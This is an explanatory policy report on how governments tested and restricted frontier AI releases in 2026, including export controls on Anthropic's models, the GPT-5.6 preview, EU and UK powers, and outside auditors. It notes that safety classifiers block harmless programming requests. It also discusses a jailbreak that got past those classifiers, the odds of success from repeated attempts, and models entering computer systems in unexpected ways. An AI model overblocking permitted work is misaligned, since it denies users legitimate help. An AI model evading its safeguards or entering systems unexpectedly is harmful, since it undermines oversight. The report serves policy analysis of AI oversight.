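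On 26 June the Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The 99% figure is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, each independent of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might notice so many attempts. The figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so a government that requires a fix should also test how many harmless requests it blocks.

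The two accounts of CAISI's opinion are hard to reconcile. The US official said CAISI had found the first changes inadequate. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the old safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed. It has not published its findings, so outsiders have only the statements of an unnamed official and of the company it tested.

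Anthropic also accepted conditions that went beyond the disputed jailbreak. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future model releases. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

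### GPT-5.6 and the two-week preview

While the dispute with Anthropic was still going on, the US government asked OpenAI to limit a release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been planning an open launch.

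Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers before they could use the model. The withheld messages naming approved partners, which began on 25 June, support Roytburg and Nolan's account. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 20 partners. De Mooy's figure of about 100 may include organisations that joined later.

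CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which the government's reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Lutnick, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were involved. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

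Officials asked for the limit before the additional testing, so the testing cannot have caused it. They may have been reacting to the preview of the model's capabilities that OpenAI gave the government before the launch. They may also have wanted time to examine any model this capable while their framework was unfinished.

CAISI's work probably affected what happened next. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, but he did not describe them. The reviewers might have found a serious weakness in the safeguards or asked for minor adjustments. It is also not public what result would have led officials to refuse. The case is good evidence that CAISI's tests were a condition of the release, but it does little to show that they made the model safer.

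### Purchasing decisions and public warnings

The most drastic purchasing decision of 2026 followed a contract dispute rather than a test. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose". When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American business. By May the NSA was nevertheless testing Anthropic's Mythos, which suggests that officials did not doubt the technology. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek better show how test results could guide buyers, although they were advice to businesses and did not bind federal purchasers.

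Governments can base public warnings on their own tests or on what companies report. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tightened its advice in response to UK AISI's results on Zero Energy. The United States issued a warning about cryptography on 2 December 2026, in a joint statement from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. According to The Paypers, a trade publication for the payments industry, the agencies confirmed that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat.

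In this case, the developers found the problem and the government judged its consequences. This division of work is sensible because officials know which systems depend on a particular form of encryption and who might attack them. But the conclusion is worded so narrowly that it would still be true if the threat were immediate for a few systems or became widespread in a year.

In their statement, the agencies urge government and industry to upgrade their systems faster, and they expect criminals and hostile states to have similar AI capabilities eventually. The statement builds on Executive Order 14412 of June 2026, which aims to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to resist quantum computers). The agencies did not identify the affected cryptography or set any deadlines, so a bank can't tell whether its systems are at risk or whether the planned move to post-quantum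 methods would remove the weakness. Withholding the technical method is reasonable, but the agencies could still privately tell operators of critical systems what to replace first, and they have promised closer contact with those operators.

### Is the voluntary framework a licence?

The administration's position rests first on Executive Order 14409, which disclaims any compulsory licence for new models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, explains that the government invites companies to take part but does not compel them. Officials can add that the government imposed the June export controls over one problem, after hours of requests, and lifted them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. An administration official told Axios at the time that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the level of Mythos.

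But the same official said that any model at that level or above would need to go through the administration first, so that the government could harden its own defences. For such models, this requirement is close to a licence. Lutnick used similar language when he announced the end of the controls, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

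The Center for American Progress argues that several steps together created a licensing system without clear authority from Congress. Officials set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can have the model. The center treats the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and notes that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later. The two events may be connected, but OpenAI might have agreed to a short preview anyway. Reuters reported that Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" and objected mainly to "the government picking the customers". According to Axios, OpenAI also argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

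No law requires a developer to get permission under the framework, but a company with a model as capable as Mythos would now take a large risk by releasing it over the administration's objections. For those few companies, the framework works much like a licensing system without the usual benefits. A licence holder normally knows the criteria, can appeal a refusal and can expect to keep selling an approved product. Anthropic had given the government notice of Fable and a chance to test its safeguards, yet it lost both models three days after the launch.

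The legal basis for the threat is uncertain. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites a Harvard Law Review analysis for the point that when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, a customer that lost access to the models, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute allowed the order and that Congress must clearly authorise a decision of such economic and political importance. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". A ruling against the government would make the framework more genuinely voluntary, though officials could still put pressure on companies through federal contracts.

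Some critics oppose any such restrictions. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, argues that criminals will ignore export rules and that the government should concentrate on strengthening defences. His argument is convincing when weaker models have the same ability as the restricted ones, as they apparently did in the Amazon case, but less so when only one or two hosted models have it. Restricting those models would keep the ability from most attackers for a while.

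Others want to give the government more formal power. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and suggests a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn a decision. Rasser proposes a new review agency, built on CAISI, that would examine frontier models for 30 days before release and match its response to what it found.

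| Finding | Response under Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch, then monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more record-keeping |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute national security threat | An emergency order and a classified review |

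If Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is right, this scheme would have led to a patch and some monitoring. Anthropic made a patch anyway, after its customers had lost access for almost three weeks.

For urgent claims, the agency would have 72 hours to check the evidence before ordering a temporary remedy, and 30 days to explain its decision in writing. Rasser thinks this is feasible because the agency would already have the model's results from the earlier review and would only need to check one new claim. That is plausible for a software exploit, but checking a model's answer in biology may take laboratory work. And 72 hours is a long time if attackers are already using the method, so the agency would also need the power to order a brief pause immediately.

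The proposal depends on money that CAISI does not have. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year, more than eight times what Congress gives CAISI annually.

### European powers and British persuasion

The European Union has already put such powers into law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model when the provider's documents are not enough to show whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, a danger serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, and for the source code.

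If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing to give access for an evaluation, whereas British and American testers cannot penalize a refusal.

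A government evaluation in Europe can therefore lead directly to a legal penalty. The provider has a right to respond and can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. These protections address many of the complaints about the American order, but they take time, so the process is better suited to a provider that has neglected a known danger for months than to one whose model was jailbroken the day before. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge how firmly it will use them.

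Britain has no comparable statute. If a developer refused to fix a serious weakness that UK AISI had found, ministers could criticise the company or stop buying its products, but they could not use an AI law to block the release. UK AISI has still had considerable influence, because developers value its findings and the National Cyber Security Centre can use them to advise everyone else. This approach works while developers want to cooperate, and the European powers would be most useful with a developer that does not.

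### How developers use the results

Developers base release decisions mainly on their own tests. Anthropic judged that people could misuse Fable's abilities in fields such as cybersecurity, so it gave the model strong safeguards before releasing it to the public. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the limit would be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

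Test results from governments and other outsiders serve partly as a check on developers and partly as a defence for them. When the administration acted against Fable, Anthropic cited earlier testing by the US government and UK AISI as evidence that it had released the model responsibly. Altman gave a commercial reason for taking such tests seriously. According to Quartz, he told reporters that developers who want to offer powerful models widely need confidence in their safety claims, or "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

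When Anthropic quoted CAISI's favourable opinion of its safeguards, readers could not see CAISI's reasons or any criticisms. CAISI's agreements could let it confirm or correct any public description of its results. A few sentences would usually be enough and need not reveal how the test worked.

The Amazon dispute also led several companies to seek a common way of judging jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

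By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added capability and breadth. It might score high on ease of use, because it mostly involved asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. The overall result would depend on how the companies weigh the criteria, which they have not publicly settled. Added capability should probably count most, since an easy way to get something already available does little harm. Developers benefit from low scores, so a government tester or an outside researcher should score serious cases separately.

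On 30 June, Anthropic further promised to give designated government agencies early access to models that significantly extend what AI can do in fields relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to provide staff and computing time for the tests, and to share new safeguards after a serious jailbreak so that officials can check them.

### What auditors could take over

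The auditors required by the White House accord will work for its six signatories: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December, the companies and the administration set the dates, which CNA reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
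| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

The companies may therefore hire an auditor a month before they have the standards for it to check. The auditor might help write the standards and then judge the company against them. Rules on financial auditing restrict this kind of overlap, and a similar rule would make the accord's auditors more credible. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as with other contractors.

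The planned controls mainly cover whether models behave as intended, including whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The auditors would therefore help prevent incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but they would contribute little to judging whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. Governments would still have to do most of that work.

Auditors could help governments most by checking what happens after a test. A government team may have access to a model for a few weeks, while an auditor can return throughout the year. The auditor could confirm that the developer fixed the weaknesses the government found, and that the version on sale has the same safeguards as the version the government tested. The auditor would need at least a summary of the government's findings, so the agencies would have to allow developers to share one.

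State laws also give outside evaluators a larger role. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. New York's requirement for transparency reports begins in January 2027. Disclosure shows readers which companies rely on their own judgement, which may push those companies to seek outside checks. A state law that requires an audit has more force than the accord, because the state can punish companies that ignore the law and can set rules on who qualifies as an auditor.

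The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with some exceptions. Evaluators who meet the European standard could do some of the American work too, if the US and the EU accepted each other's qualifications.

The supply of qualified people will limit all of this. METR refuses payment from developers, and several other experienced groups already have work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will compete for the remaining qualified people, some of whom now work for governments.
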